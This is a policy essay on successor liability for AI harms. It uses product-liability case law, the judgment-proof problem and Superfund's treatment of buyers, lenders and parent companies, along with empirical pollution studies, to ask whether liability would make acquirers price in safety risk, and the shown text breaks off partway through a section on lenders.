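# Successor Liability for AI Harms: Would It Make Acquirers and Investors Price In Safety Risk?

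## What successor liability is and why a firm's assets limit its care

Successor liability is the rule that a company taking over a business also takes over liability for harm the business did earlier. In the United States, judges have made most of this law, state by state. It matters most when the original firm has sold its business, distributed the money to its owners and closed, leaving an injured person nobody else to sue. The leading cases concern ladders, power presses and sawmills. A legislature could write the same kind of rule for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). The case for doing so rests as much on prices as on compensating victims, because a buyer that will be liable for an AI company's past harms ought to pay less for a dangerous company.

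Suppose a start-up sells hospitals an AI model that checks prescriptions, and the model occasionally approves a fatal combination of drugs. A large technology company buys the model, code, trade name and customer list for $50 million in cash. The start-up pays its known debts, distributes the rest to its founders and investors, and dissolves. Six months later, a copy installed before the acquisition approves prescriptions that kill several patients, and their families sue. The start-up no longer exists, and its founders took their money lawfully. The large company has ample funds and sells the same model under the same name, but it never agreed to accept liability for copies the start-up sold.

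### The default rule and its four exceptions

Whether the families can recover depends first on the legal form of the deal. *Successor Liability* (Matheson 2011) compares three forms. In a merger, two companies become one, and by statute the survivor owes whatever either of them owed. In a share purchase, the acquirer buys the target's shares, and the target becomes a subsidiary that keeps its own liabilities. If those liabilities exceed the subsidiary's value, the acquirer loses only its investment, unless a court applies veil piercing, which means ignoring the subsidiary's separate legal existence and making its owner pay. An acquirer can get much the same protection in a merger by setting up an empty subsidiary and merging the target into it.

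In an asset purchase, the acquirer buys selected property from the target and normally does not take on the target's debts and liabilities. Matheson compares this to buying a used car, where the new owner does not owe damages to a pedestrian the seller hit the week before. Two reasons support the rule: the buyer did nothing wrong, and business property is easier to sell when buyers know what they are getting.

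Courts make four exceptions to the rule that a buyer of assets does not take on the seller's liabilities. The first applies when the buyer assumed the liabilities, in the contract or by its conduct. The second applies when the deal was a merger in substance, meaning that the seller's owners become shareholders in the buyer, the seller closes, the buyer takes on the debts needed to keep the business running, and the same managers and staff carry on in the same place. Courts in some states require all of these features, while courts in others weigh them. The third applies when the buyer is a continuation of the seller, usually with the same owners or directors under a new name. The fourth applies when the parties arranged the sale to cheat the seller's creditors, and the usual evidence is a sham price.

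The limits of these exceptions are unclear. West's *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability* describes a New York case about two companies that bought the assets of the boot seller Hunter Boot USA but not its lease. The landlord sued both for the unpaid rent, and in 2025 an appeals court let the claim go forward on the theory that the buyers were a continuation of the old firm. The law firm Reed Smith warns private equity buyers that keeping the seller's name, web domain, trademarks or suppliers raises the risk of successor liability.

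None of this helps the families in the hospital case. A stranger paid cash at a fair price and promised nothing about old copies.

### Two wider tests

Herbert Ray was in almost the same position when he fell, in March 1969, from a ladder made by the Alad Corporation. Alad had sold its plant, name and goodwill the previous July for a little over $207,000 and had dissolved within two months. The new owner went on making the same ladders with the same workers under the same name. In *Ray v. Alad Corp* (1977), the Supreme Court of California found that none of the four exceptions applied but held that the new company could be liable anyway. Under this rule, now known as the product-line rule, a company that buys a manufacturing business and keeps producing its line takes on strict liability for defects in units the previous owner sold. Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant was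 careless.

The court gave three reasons for holding the new company liable. First, the sale and dissolution had left Ray with almost no remedy against the maker. Second, the new company had the designs, staff and records to estimate the risk, and could spread its cost over current customers. Third, it was benefiting from a reputation that the old company could not have had without being responsible for its ladders. The court also noted that if a sale ends liability, the buyer will pay more for the business and the seller will keep the difference.

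Six months earlier, the Supreme Court of Michigan had reached a similar result by different reasoning in *Turner v. Bituminous Casualty Co* (1976). Charles Turner lost both hands in a power press whose maker had sold its whole business to the Harris-Intertype Corporation for $6.38 million in cash, changed its name, and dissolved. The court applied the test for a merger in substance but dropped the requirement that the seller's owners receive shares in the buyer, reasoning that an injured worker has the same problem whether the buyer paid in cash or in shares. The remaining test was continuity of the enterprise, which meant that the business carries on much as before, the seller shuts down, and the buyer takes on the ordinary obligations needed to keep the business going. The court counted the fact that the buyer had presented itself to customers as the old firm as further evidence of continuity.

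Harris-Intertype objected that such a rule would cripple the market for cash sales. The majority replied that companies buy each other by merger all the time, even though the buyer inherits all the seller's liabilities. Once buyers knew the rule, they could buy insurance, demand an indemnity (the seller's promise to repay later losses), hold part of the price in escrow to secure that promise, or pay less. The judges made this prediction without data, but it makes up most of the argument for extending such a rule to AI.

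### How far the wider tests have spread

Few states have adopted either the product-line rule or the continuity-of-enterprise rule. Campbell (2017), in *Product Line Liability Just Doesn't Fly*, a survey by a defence lawyer, names seven states that follow the product-line rule, which are California, Connecticut, Mississippi, New Jersey, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington. Campbell's table adds Indiana and marks Nevada and South Carolina as likely, but the law firm Butler Snow treats Mississippi's approval as a remark that did not decide the case. A fair count is between six and ten. About half a dozen states follow the continuity-of-enterprise rule. Campbell lists Alabama, Michigan, Mississippi, New Hampshire and New York, though New York's highest court has not endorsed it. The table adds Alaska, where a bill was introduced in the state legislature to reverse the state court's decision.

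Even where courts accept them, the tests are narrow. Stanley (1998) counted only two California rulings in more than twenty years that had held a buyer liable under the product-line rule. California's appeal court refused to extend the rule to negligence in *Monarch Bay II v. Professional Service Industries, Inc* (1999), where the owner of an apartment complex hit by a landslide sued the company that had bought one of its engineering firms. Michigan's appeals court likewise treats continuity of the enterprise as a looser test meant for defective-product cases, according to Warner Norcross + Judd's *COA says that the mere continuation exception to a successor corporation's non-liability* (2016). Butler Snow adds that a buyer can escape the product-line rule by changing the design. An AI acquirer might do this within weeks by retraining the model. So the families would need to sue in a state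 that accepts one of the tests and persuade the court that a model is a product, and the buyer would need to have left the model largely unchanged.

Most courts that considered the product-line rule rejected it, and the New York Court of Appeals collected their reasons in *Semenetz v Sherling & Walden, Inc* (2006). A child had lost parts of several fingers in a sawmill whose maker later sold most of its assets for $300,000. The court reasoned that the victim's lack of a remedy did not justify charging someone else. It said that small manufacturers struggle to insure against another firm's products and cannot raise prices to cover them. The threat of ruinous claims would deter buyers and lead owners to break up sound businesses. A buyer that had paid for the seller's goodwill would in effect pay for it twice. Making the buyer pay would also do nothing for safety, because it never had a chance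 to remove the defect. The court added that a change this large should be left to legislatures.

The complaint about paying twice applies only to buyers taken by surprise, since buyers will deduct the expected claims from the price once the rule is public. The fear that owners will break up their firms is harder to dismiss. The Michigan majority thought that owners would usually get more by selling the business whole at a reduced price, but neither court counted how many firms were actually broken up. The strongest objection is about safety, since the buyer could not have fixed the sawmill. But the seller could have, and a seller who expects a dangerous product to lower the price has a reason to. That incentive depends on whether the price actually falls, which is a question about markets that none of these courts could settle.

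### Limited liability and the judgment-proof problem

Victims can sue the start-up while it exists, but it might still not take care, partly because of limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. The founders' worst outcome is a worthless company, whether the model does $60 million of harm or $60 billion.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what follows. A firm is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court might award. Somebody with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. For a firm with assets *A* that may cause harm *L* with probability *p*,

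expected payment = *p* × min(*L*, *A*)

where min(*L*, *A*) is the smaller of the two. Say the hospital start-up is worth $50 million, and there is a 2 per cent chance that its model will do $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $20 million. The start-up's expected payment is $1 million. A testing programme that costs $5 million and halves the risk would spare patients $10 million in expected harm and spare the firm half a million, so a firm that looks only at its own money will skip it.

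More generally, suppose the probability of harm, *p*(*x*), falls as the firm spends more on care, *x*. The socially best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. Under strict liability, a firm that cannot cover the harm and weighs only expected costs minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*A* instead. It stops spending when another dollar would cut the probability by less than 1/*A*, although more care is socially worthwhile until the cut falls to 1/*L*. For the hospital start-up, *L* is twenty times *A*, so the firm will pay for a precaution only if it is at least twenty times as effective per dollar as the minimum that would make it socially worthwhile. Shavell shows that an injurer with assets below some level takes no care at all. Such a firm will also enter dangerous lines of business that it would avoid if it bore the whole expected loss.

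Shavell found that a firm's limited assets are less of a problem under negligence, where the injurer pays only if it was careless, because taking proper care removes the liability entirely. That result assumes that care takes effort, not money. A reply, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that when care costs money, strict liability can lead to more care than negligence does. Testing an AI model costs money, so a drafter should not assume that negligence would lead to more care than strict liability.

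A sale makes the problem worse than the formula suggests, because once the start-up has dissolved, *A* is zero for anyone injured later. Successor liability makes the acquirer's assets available to pay those claims. Matheson stresses that all of the acquirer's assets are exposed, not just the value of what it bought.

Among Shavell's remedies is extending liability to other parties who have assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. An acquirer has the assets, but it had no control over the start-up when the model was trained, so it can influence the start-up's care only through the price it will pay. A lower sale price charges the seller for expected harm in advance, much as an insurance premium would, and a firm may be able to pay that charge even if it could not pay for the harm itself. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of harm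 but whose expected harm is only about $100,000, and points out that many firms unable to pay the first sum could pay the second. Shavell's warning about insurance also applies here. If insurers cannot observe how careful a firm is, forcing it to buy full cover leads it to take no care, because its premium is the same either way.

### The chain from liability to care

The case for a successor rule on AI therefore rests on a chain of four steps:

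1. The acquirer will owe for harm the target did earlier.
2. Because it will owe, it inspects the target's safety before buying.
3. Because it has inspected, it offers less for an unsafe target.
4. Because founders and early investors see that discount coming, they spend on safety from the start.

Each step is a claim about behaviour that evidence could show to be false.

Whether the acquirer will be liable is the least certain of these under present law. Matheson counted more than 500 reported decisions on successor liability in under two years and called the doctrine a trap even for the very wary. Legislation does not necessarily remove this uncertainty. Under Superfund (CERCLA), the 1980 US law that makes owners, operators and others pay to clean up hazardous sites, courts agreed that successor companies can be liable but then split over which buyers count as successors, as FindLaw's *CERCLA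 Successor Liability* recounts. An acquirer can also avoid buying a company by using a licence-and-hire deal, in which it licenses the technology and hires the key staff. A drafter can increase the acquirer's exposure with joint and several liability, under which any one responsible party can be made to pay the whole bill. If the founders share responsibility but have spent their money, the acquirer then pays their part too.

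Due diligence is a buyer's or investor's investigation of a business before committing money. Buyers almost certainly do more of it when old claims can follow the assets, and the law firm Taft's *Successor Liability Risks in Asset Purchase Agreements* reports that prudent buyers have stepped up their checks for this reason. But a few weeks of checking may not reveal what a model will do in a hospital, and a drafter cannot ensure that it does by requiring the checks.

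Choi (2007), *Successor Liability and Asymmetric Information*, has the most useful theory of how liability affects the sale price. If the buyer knows as much about the liability as the seller does, every worthwhile acquisition goes ahead and the seller takes the right amount of care. If the seller knows more, some worthwhile deals collapse and the seller takes too little care. A buyer who cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one discounts both by the same amount, so the careful founder gets no higher price. Choi's remedy is to raise damages against sellers and lower them against buyers, which works only while the seller still has money. A start-up that has paid out its cash and dissolved cannot pay those damages, so Shavell's problem remains.

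Successor liability gives founders a reason to spend on safety only if they also expect to sell and consider the sale price when deciding how much testing to do, perhaps years before the sale and with little cash. Founders who expect to fail or stay independent have no sale price to protect.

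## How Superfund made buyers, parents and lenders answer for pollution

The United States has already made buyers of polluted land pay for harm that happened before they bought it. According to Erdevig's *Lenders and environmental policies*, Congress began investigating toxic waste because of conditions in 1978 at Love Canal, a community in upstate New York built on an abandoned dump. Congress passed Superfund in December 1980 but left many gaps in it, which judges filled case by case. It later loosened the rules for buyers in 1986 and 2002 and for lenders in 1996. Anyone drafting a successor liability rule for AI would face most of the same choices.

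### 1980: whom to charge

The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* still lists the four groups that Congress said must pay: the present owner and operator of a site, anyone who owned or operated it when the waste went in, anyone who arranged for their waste to go there, and transporters who chose the site. The present owner is liable even if it had nothing to do with the waste, so anyone who bought a polluted site also took on the cleanup. In the ladder and power-press cases, judges had asked whether one company was the successor to another. Under Superfund, owning the site is also enough to make a company liable. An AI statute on the same pattern would hold a model's current owners liable, however they acquired it.

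The four groups owe the cost of the cleanup, damages for harm to natural resources and the cost of health studies. Neighbours who fall ill cannot claim damages under the Act. Damages are capped at $50 million for each release unless wilful misconduct or a breach of safety rules caused it, but cleanup costs have no cap. A defendant avoids liability only by proving that an act of God, an act of war or an unconnected third party was the sole cause. *Emerging Contours of the CERCLA "Innocent Purchaser" Defense* (Wolf, 1990) explains that blaming a third party did not help most buyers, because a purchase contract connects the buyer with the seller.

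Courts have read the Superfund Act as imposing liability that is strict, normally joint and several, and retroactive to waste from before 1980, though Congress wrote none of this into the Act. For the standard of liability, the U.S. Code refers to the Clean Water Act. James Florio, a New Jersey congressman, told the House in the final debates that judges would also draw on "traditional and evolving principles of common law". In 1986 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned that the Act could not work unless it covered past conduct, according to *Corporate Successor Liability Law Under CERCLA* (Slaughter, Gates and Landreth, 2003). Joint and several liability means that one owner can face the entire bill, which may far exceed what the land would be worth clean (Leas and Hannaman, 2025, *Managing Lender Liability*). A defendant can limit its share by showing a reasonable basis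 for dividing the harm, as two railways did at the Supreme Court in *Burlington Northern and Santa Fe Railway Company v. United States* (2009).

Retroactive liability raised money for cleanups but could not have made anyone more careful in the past. A company that bought a factory in 1965 had no reason to ask for a discount for a liability that Congress created fifteen years later. Slaughter and colleagues, who defend the broad reading, accept this and argue that Congress knowingly put cleanup ahead of past buyers' expectations.

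Congress also let a buyer and seller use an indemnity to decide which of them finally bears the cost, but the government can still collect from either one. A drafter who wants both compensation and bargaining over price could copy this provision almost word for word.

### 1986: whether ignorance excuses a buyer

In 1986 Congress gave land buyers a narrow defense against liability. A purchase would no longer count as a connection with the polluter if the waste was already there when the buyer took over and the buyer neither knew of it nor had reason to know. To show it had no reason to know, the buyer had to have made "all appropriate inquiry" into past owners and uses, in line with good commercial or customary practice. Judges were to consider the buyer's expertise, how obvious the contamination was, whether an inspection could have detected it, and how the price compared with what the land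 would be worth if clean.

A buyer who suspected pollution and negotiated a large discount was creating evidence against its own innocence, which fits poorly with the argument that liability makes buyers price in risk. A buyer who inspected, found waste and bought anyway had no defence, so the 1986 rule rewarded inspections that found nothing.

Even a clean inspection might not protect a buyer. In *BCW Associates v. Occidental Chemical*, which Wolf describes, a consultant had reported no problem, but the judge rejected the defence because the buyer had grounds for suspicion and should have looked further. The buyer in *Wickland Oil Terminals v. ASARCO* also lost, having known from state agencies that metal slag on the site was leaching into local waters. Judges were more lenient towards people who had never been in a position to investigate. One court let the children of a scrap company's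 founder use the defence without any investigation because they had received their shares as gifts and taken no part in running the business. Wolf advised commercial buyers to treat the investigation as something they would one day have to defend in court.

### Companies that take over the polluter

The 1980 law did not say whether a company that absorbs a member of one of the four groups also takes on its liability. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, answered that question in *Smith Land & Improvement Corp. v. Celotex Corp.* (1988). Smith Land owned a tract with a large pile of asbestos waste. In 1984 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told the company to deal with the pile or repay the government for doing so. Smith Land spent about $219,000 and then sued Celotex and Rapid-American, claiming they had inherited the Philip Carey Company through a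 series of deals that began in 1967. Carey had made the pile and sold the land in 1963.

The trial judge dismissed the case on the principle of buyer beware. The company that bought the land from Carey had inspected it five times and had treated the pile as a drawback, so the judge assumed that the price already reflected the risk. The Third Circuit disagreed, because barring such claims entirely would discourage owners from cleaning up promptly. But it allowed judges to consider any discount when dividing cleanup costs, so that a buyer who paid less because of the pollution is not compensated twice. The same adjustment would suit an AI rule that lets acquirers recover from sellers.

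The court held that a company that merges or consolidates with a polluter takes on the polluter's liability. It reasoned that taxpayers would otherwise bear the cost, even though the original company, its successors and their shareholders had gained from cheap disposal and the public had gained little or nothing. It also told the trial judge to follow the doctrine of most states and ignore unusually narrow statutes, because otherwise a polluter could avoid liability by merging in a lenient state.

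*Smith Land* concerned only mergers, so it left open whether asset buyers were liable. EPA's lawyers had argued as early as 1984 that a buyer who carries on the business should be. The Fourth Circuit in 1992 and the Second Circuit in 1996 agreed and adopted the substantial continuity test, which is close to Michigan's continuity-of-enterprise rule. Judges weighed eight factors, such as whether the buyer had kept the seller's supervisors and plant, and no single factor decided the case. One court used the test against a waste company that had bought an oil recycler's trucks, equipment and customer lists. The test mattered mainly for waste that the seller had sent elsewhere, since a buyer of the polluted land was already liable as its owner.

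The test did not last. In 1998 the Supreme Court held in *Bestfoods*, a case about parent companies, that Congress's silence did not create an exception to ordinary company law. In October 2003, Slaughter and colleagues, environmental lawyers, argued that the ruling did not affect successors and listed six trial courts that had kept using the test. They also said that critics had produced no evidence that it deterred asset sales or led owners to break up firms. Later that year, the Second Circuit abandoned the test in *New York v. National Services Industries*. The Third Circuit rejected it in 2005 and the Eighth in 2007. In most of the country, a buyer of assets is now liable for waste the seller left at other sites only under the four traditional exceptions. Judges had extended the liability without clear statutory language and later withdrew it because that language was missing, so a legislature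 that wants buyers of AI assets to take on liability needs to say so in the statute.

### Lenders and the capacity to influence

In 1980, Congress excluded from its definition of an owner or operator anyone who held a claim on a site mainly to secure a loan and did not participate in managing it, but it did not say what participating in management meant. A trial court in Pennsylvania held in *United States v. Mirabile* (1985) that a lender lost this protection only by controlling the site's day-to-day operations. A year later, another trial court denied the protection to Maryland Bank & Trust, which had foreclosed on a polluted property, bought it at the foreclosure sale and owned it for nearly four years. Erdevig puts the bank's bill at more than half a million dollars.

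*United States v. Fleet Factors Corp* (1990), an Eleventh Circuit decision, frightened the banks. Fleet Factors had lent money to a cloth-printing company in Georgia against its unpaid invoices, with the plant, stock and equipment as security. After the company failed, Fleet hired contractors to auction and remove the equipment. They left behind more than 700 drums that allegedly held toxic chemicals and 44 truckloads of asbestos material, and EPA spent nearly $500,000 on the site. The appeals court rejected the *Mirabile* test and said that a lender could be liable if its part in the borrower's financial management showed a "capacity to influence" the treatment of hazardous waste, even if the lender had made no decisions about waste.

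The judges reasoned that lenders who expected to be liable would examine a borrower's waste systems before lending and put the risk into the terms of the loan. Borrowers with poor systems would then pay more for credit, which would give them a strong reason to improve. *The Law of Environmental Lender Liability* (Burcat, Shorey and colleagues, 1991) sets out this reasoning at length. The argument for successor liability for AI follows the same steps, with the acquirer in the lender's place.

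Banks reported a quite different reaction. The American Bankers Association estimated that 75 per cent of banks had changed how they lent to businesses such as petrol stations. Leas and Hannaman cite a 1990 poll in which 43 per cent of community banks had stopped lending to some higher-risk kinds of business, and a 1991 survey in which 62.5 per cent of banks had turned down applicants over environmental liability. Erdevig, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, heard of a bank that took a loss rather than foreclose on a scrap yard. In 1989, the trial judge in *Guidice v. BFG Electroplating* had already warned that if lenders became liable too easily, they would cut off troubled borrowers and call in their loans.

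Others thought the banks were exaggerating. Fogarty (1991), in *The Legal Case Against Lender Liability*, pointed out that the appeals court had only refused to end the case without a trial, and that under its test a lender first had to take an actual part in the borrower's management. Fogarty worked in EPA's enforcement office but was writing personally. The government's account of the facts supports this reading, since it said Fleet had approved shipments, set prices, decided when to lay off workers and controlled access to the plant. The Southern Finance Project titled its report *Crying Wolf*, and environmental groups said the threat of liability was usefully making lenders investigate.

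Fogarty's legal reading is persuasive, but it does not show that the banks' caution was harmless. Fogarty conceded that credit for risky businesses would probably stay scarce until the fears went away, whether or not they were justified. The poll figures show that banks refused loans, but not how many of the refusals came from *Fleet Factors*, because the banks were seeking relief when they answered and a wave of loan defaults was making them cautious anyway.

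The Ninth Circuit soon took a narrower view in *In re Bergsoe Metal Corp*, holding that a lender could be liable only if it had done some actual managing. EPA wrote a similar rule in 1992, but the D.C. Circuit struck it down two years later in *Kelley v. EPA* because Congress had not given the agency power to define who was liable. EPA and the Justice Department promised to follow the rule in their own cases, but private parties could still sue. A drafter who expects a regulator to clarify an AI liability rule should therefore explicitly give the regulator that power.

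Congress ended the dispute in 1996. The lender amendments came from the banking committees and passed inside an appropriations act several thousand pages long, with no public hearing on their wording (Buzbee 1996, *CERCLA's New Safe Harbors for Banks, Lenders, and Fiduciaries*). Under the amendments, participating in management means actually participating, and merely having "the capacity to influence" does not count. Before foreclosure, a lender now loses its protection only if it takes charge of the borrower's handling of hazardous waste or runs the business much as a manager would. After foreclosure, it must try to sell the property as soon as is commercially reasonable.

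Congress also listed things that lenders may do without becoming liable, and EPA's *CERCLA Lender Liability Exemption* (2007) repeats many of them. A lender may inspect the site, write environmental conditions into the loan, enforce them and require a cleanup. The list removed a reason not to monitor borrowers, because under *Fleet Factors* a lender could reasonably fear that close monitoring would make it liable. The protection has limits. In 2007 New York State accused HSBC of seizing a failing chemical company's operating funds and refusing to pay for the disposal of its waste, which later leaked. HSBC denied the allegations and settled for $115,680 in costs and an $850,000 penalty.

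Buzbee expected the amendments to make lenders insist on site investigations less often, although lenders would still care whether polluted land was good security for a loan. Investors in risky companies would also have a reason to lend instead of buying shares, because only lenders had a written exemption. Buzbee noted that the amendments did not address loans that come with options to buy shares later. A drafter would need to close that gap for AI start-ups.

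### Parent companies

Congress had not mentioned parent companies either, and the appeals courts disagreed about them. *United States v. Bestfoods* (Hopkins, 1999) describes two lines of cases. In *United States v. Kayser-Roth Corp*, the First Circuit held a parent liable for active involvement in its subsidiary's business, reasoning that judges should read a cleanup statute generously. In *Joslyn Manufacturing v. T.L. James*, the Fifth Circuit refused to hold a parent liable for its subsidiary because Congress had not clearly set aside limited liability.

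In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a parent company can be liable for pollution at its subsidiary's plant in two ways. CPC International, which later became Bestfoods, had owned a subsidiary that ran a polluting chemical plant in Michigan. A parent is liable for what its subsidiary did only if a court pierces the corporate veil, which usually requires a sham or a fraud. A parent is liable for its own conduct if it operated the plant itself, meaning it managed, directed or carried out work specifically related to pollution, such as waste disposal or decisions about environmental compliance. Even complete control of the subsidiary is not enough. If the same people sit on both boards, judges should not assume that they were acting for the parent when they made decisions for the subsidiary.

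The Court sent the case back because of one CPC employee, who had no job at the subsidiary but had played a conspicuous part in handling the plant's toxic risks. Hopkins notes that the Court left open how much involvement amounts to operating a plant, and whether state or federal law governs veil piercing. The Department of Justice's *Statement by Lois J. Schiffer* (1998), issued the day of the ruling, presented the decision as reaffirming that polluters should pay. But a parent that wants to avoid liability now has a reason to keep its own experts out of a subsidiary's waste decisions. Applied to AI, the same rule would discourage a parent from sending its safety staff into a subsidiary's laboratory. Congress dealt with this problem for lenders by listing forms of oversight that don't make them liable, but it has never done so for parents.

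### 2002: protecting buyers who know

By the 1990s the main complaint about Superfund was that it kept buyers away, while earlier complaints had been about buyers surprised by liability. Banks and developers preferred clean land in the suburbs to old city industrial sites that might be polluted. Leas and Hannaman describe how this pushed building outwards and left inner-city residents with fewer jobs. By 1995 about 21 states had voluntary cleanup programmes, which offered relief from state liability in return for a cleanup. EPA had offered some buyers a promise not to sue since 1989, but Wolf found the conditions too strict for most deals.

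In 2002 Congress created a defence for bona fide prospective purchasers, which is available even to buyers who knew about the pollution. It covers purchases after January 11, 2002, and Congress widened it for tenants in 2018. The buyer must prove that all the disposal happened before the purchase and that it made the required inquiries. It must then take reasonable steps to stop continuing leaks and limit exposure, give legal notices, cooperate with the cleanup and obey restrictions on the use of the land. The buyer must also have no family, corporate or financial tie to a liable party beyond the ordinary documents of the sale, and it cannot be the product of a liable company's reorganisation, which stops a polluter from selling the site to itself.

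The 2002 defence corrected the flaw in the 1986 one by letting a buyer who finds waste disclose it, bargain over it and still be protected. But a protected buyer no longer expects to pay for the whole cleanup, so it has less reason to insist on a lower price. The seller remains liable by law, but that means little once it has dissolved. Congress accepted that trade-off to get old land back into use. An AI rule meant to make sellers careful would lose much of its effect if it gave a full defence to buyers who know of a danger.

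### How site assessments became routine

In 1986, Congress made inspecting land a condition of a defence against Superfund liability. Buyers were never ordered to inspect, but the practice spread within a few years. Wolf wrote in 1990 that environmental investigations were standard in all commercial property deals because borrowers and lenders wanted to qualify for the defence. In 1991, Burcat and colleagues reported that businesses in many industries could hardly get a loan without paying for an environmental audit. Erdevig found that banks in five Midwestern states included legal and investigative reviews in most commercial lending secured on land.

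Lenders were probably the most insistent on environmental assessments. Buzbee argued that because lenders finance most large purchases, their demands raised the standard of inquiry for everyone and discouraged pollution more than EPA could have with its own staff. Large buyers of mortgages and sellers of property joined in. Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from banks, set assessment procedures for each apartment project it considered. The Resolution Trust Corporation, which sold off the property of failed savings institutions, planned to assess even single-family houses.

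The early assessments varied in quality because neither lenders nor the government set qualifications for the consultants. In 1993 industry representatives agreed on a voluntary standard through the American Society for Testing and Materials. In 2002 Congress told EPA to write an official rule and accepted the society's 1997 standard in the meantime. EPA now recognises the 2021 version.

Lenders kept using environmental assessments after the threat of liability to them had receded. EPA (2023) explains that the inquiry rule applies mainly to borrowers who want a defence and leaves the lender exemption as it was, but Leas and Hannaman treat an assessment as critical to a lender's decision. Contamination can wipe out the value of a lender's security and bankrupt the borrower, so lenders have their own reason to ask for one. The evidence for how quickly the practice spread comes mostly from lawyers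 and bankers describing their own work. Without counts of deals from before and after 1986, it cannot separate the effect of the purchaser defence from that of lenders' fear of liability, or from what lenders would have done anyway to protect their loans.

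## What happened to pollution when these rules were loosened or tightened

Bankers' complaints and lawyers' accounts of their own practice cannot show whether liability made anyone pollute less. Several changes in the law can, because they reached some firms and left others alone. Economists treat such changes as natural experiments, which means that they compare the two groups before and after the change. Their usual method, difference-in-differences, takes one change away from another:

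effect = (change in the group the law reached) − (change in the comparison group)

Suppose a court ruling frees some companies from liability. Over the next few years, emissions fall by 2 per cent at their plants and by 8 per cent at plants where the law stayed the same. Under this method, the estimated effect of the ruling is the gap of 6 percentage points. That estimate is right only if emissions in the two groups would otherwise have moved together, which nobody can observe. Researchers therefore check whether they moved together before the ruling, and whether the ruling appears to have affected outcomes it should not have touched, which would be a warning sign.

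Most of the evidence comes from the Toxics Release Inventory, an EPA database. Plants in listed industries with at least ten full-time employees must report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release into the ground, air and water. The plants measure their own releases. EPA can fine a plant for a false report, but the programme has no penalty for high releases, so plants have little reason to understate them. The data cover routine pollution, so they cannot show how a firm treats a small risk of one enormous harm, like the risk the hospital start-up runs, which may be the case that matters most for AI.

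### Parent companies after *Bestfoods*

Before the Supreme Court decided *Bestfoods* in 1998, a parent company's liability for its subsidiary's cleanup costs depended on where the plant was. According to Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, four federal appeals courts had held a parent liable if it actually controlled the subsidiary, three had held it liable if it merely had the power to, and the others had required veil piercing. The Supreme Court's narrower rule therefore gave parents new protection in seven circuits and changed little in the rest. About half the plants in the sample were in those seven circuits.

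The sample covers 1994 to 2003 and includes 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each. For each chemical at each plant in each year, Akey and Appel estimated:

log(1 + pounds released into the ground) = β × (newly protected by *Bestfoods*) + plant effects + parent-by-year effects + chemical-by-year effects + error

The coefficient β measures the effect of the ruling. The regression uses the log of pounds plus one because zero has no logarithm. The parent-by-year effects are the most useful terms because they make the estimate a comparison between plants with the same owner. For example, a company might have one plant in Georgia, where courts had held controlling parents liable, and another in Texas, where courts had required veil piercing. A bad year for the company or a new environmental policy at head office affects both plants, so it drops out of the comparison.

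In the five years after the ruling, ground emissions rose by 5 to 9 per cent at the newly protected plants relative to the others. The increase was about 17 per cent where the parent was a listed company. Plants with no parent showed no increase, and neither did emissions into air and water, which Superfund cleanups rarely concern. The protected plants did not produce more or hire more people, but their abatement through changes to equipment and processes fell by 15 to 17 per cent. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), the federal law on handling waste at working sites, still applied to all the plants, so the estimate measures the effect of liability on top of ordinary regulation. AI developers face far less day-to-day inspection than chemical plants, so liability could have a larger effect on them.

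Shavell's theory implies that protecting parents from liability should increase pollution only at subsidiaries too weak to pay for their own cleanups. Pollution did rise among subsidiaries with below-median credit scores and not among those with better scores. The increase was also larger where the parent was already paying for cleanups or was close to financial distress, though Akey and Appel warn that these groups differ in other ways too. After the ruling, the share of subsidiaries in the worst band of credit scores rose by about a quarter, from a base of 4.3 per cent, possibly because parents were leaving less money in companies whose debts they no longer feared having to pay.

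A parent might also have moved polluting work from Texas to Georgia, which would raise pollution at its Georgia plants without changing its total pollution. Akey and Appel tested for this by adding up pollution from each chemical across all of a parent's plants, and the increase remained about the same size.

The evidence from share prices is weaker. Parent companies with an above-median share of their plants in the affected circuits gained about 1 per cent, relative to other parents, in the week or two after the Supreme Court heard oral argument in March 1998. Their shares did not react when the Court announced its decision in June. Akey and Appel suggest that investors had already inferred the outcome from the justices' questions, which is plausible because the decision was unanimous. But the gain was too small to detect in the three days around the argument and built up afterwards. If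 investors had learned the outcome from the argument, prices should have moved sooner.

### A challenge to the emissions figures

Ground emissions are zero in nearly 85 per cent of the observations in Akey and Appel's study, and the result depends on how those zeros are handled. In *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022) used Akey and Appel's released data to reproduce one of their estimates exactly, a statistically significant increase of 0.047. They then ran the same comparison with Poisson regression, which models the pounds directly and needs no added constant. The estimate became a decrease of 0.050, too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

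The two methods can disagree because they weight plants differently. On the logged scale, a plant that goes from zero to ten pounds moves by 2.4, while one that goes from 100,000 to 200,000 pounds moves by only 0.7. Many small plants can therefore raise the logged average while the total barely changes. Cohn and colleagues traced the gap in this case mainly to differences in how widely emissions scattered around their average, which taking logs can make look like a change in level. Akey and Appel calculated their headline figure of "5 to 9 per cent" by dividing the coefficient by the average of the logged variable, so it does not mean 5 to 9 per cent more pounds.

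The challenge does not refute the original finding. Cohn and colleagues reran only the simplest version, without the comparison between plants of the same parent, and their Poisson estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a quarter. They did not retest the result on prevention, which uses a yes-or-no record of whether a plant took a preventive step and so does not depend on the logarithm of pounds released. The evidence that protected parents cut prevention is therefore stronger than the evidence that they released more pollution. The prevention finding is also more useful for AI, since a successor rule is meant to make developers spend on testing and safeguards.

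### Lenders after the 1996 Act

The 1996 lender amendments ended the "capacity to influence" test that the Eleventh Circuit had adopted in *Fleet Factors*. That court covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Bellon's 2021 draft of *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* compared plants in those states with plants elsewhere in the country, before and after the change. It matched EPA records to confidential Census Bureau data on employment, production and ownership.

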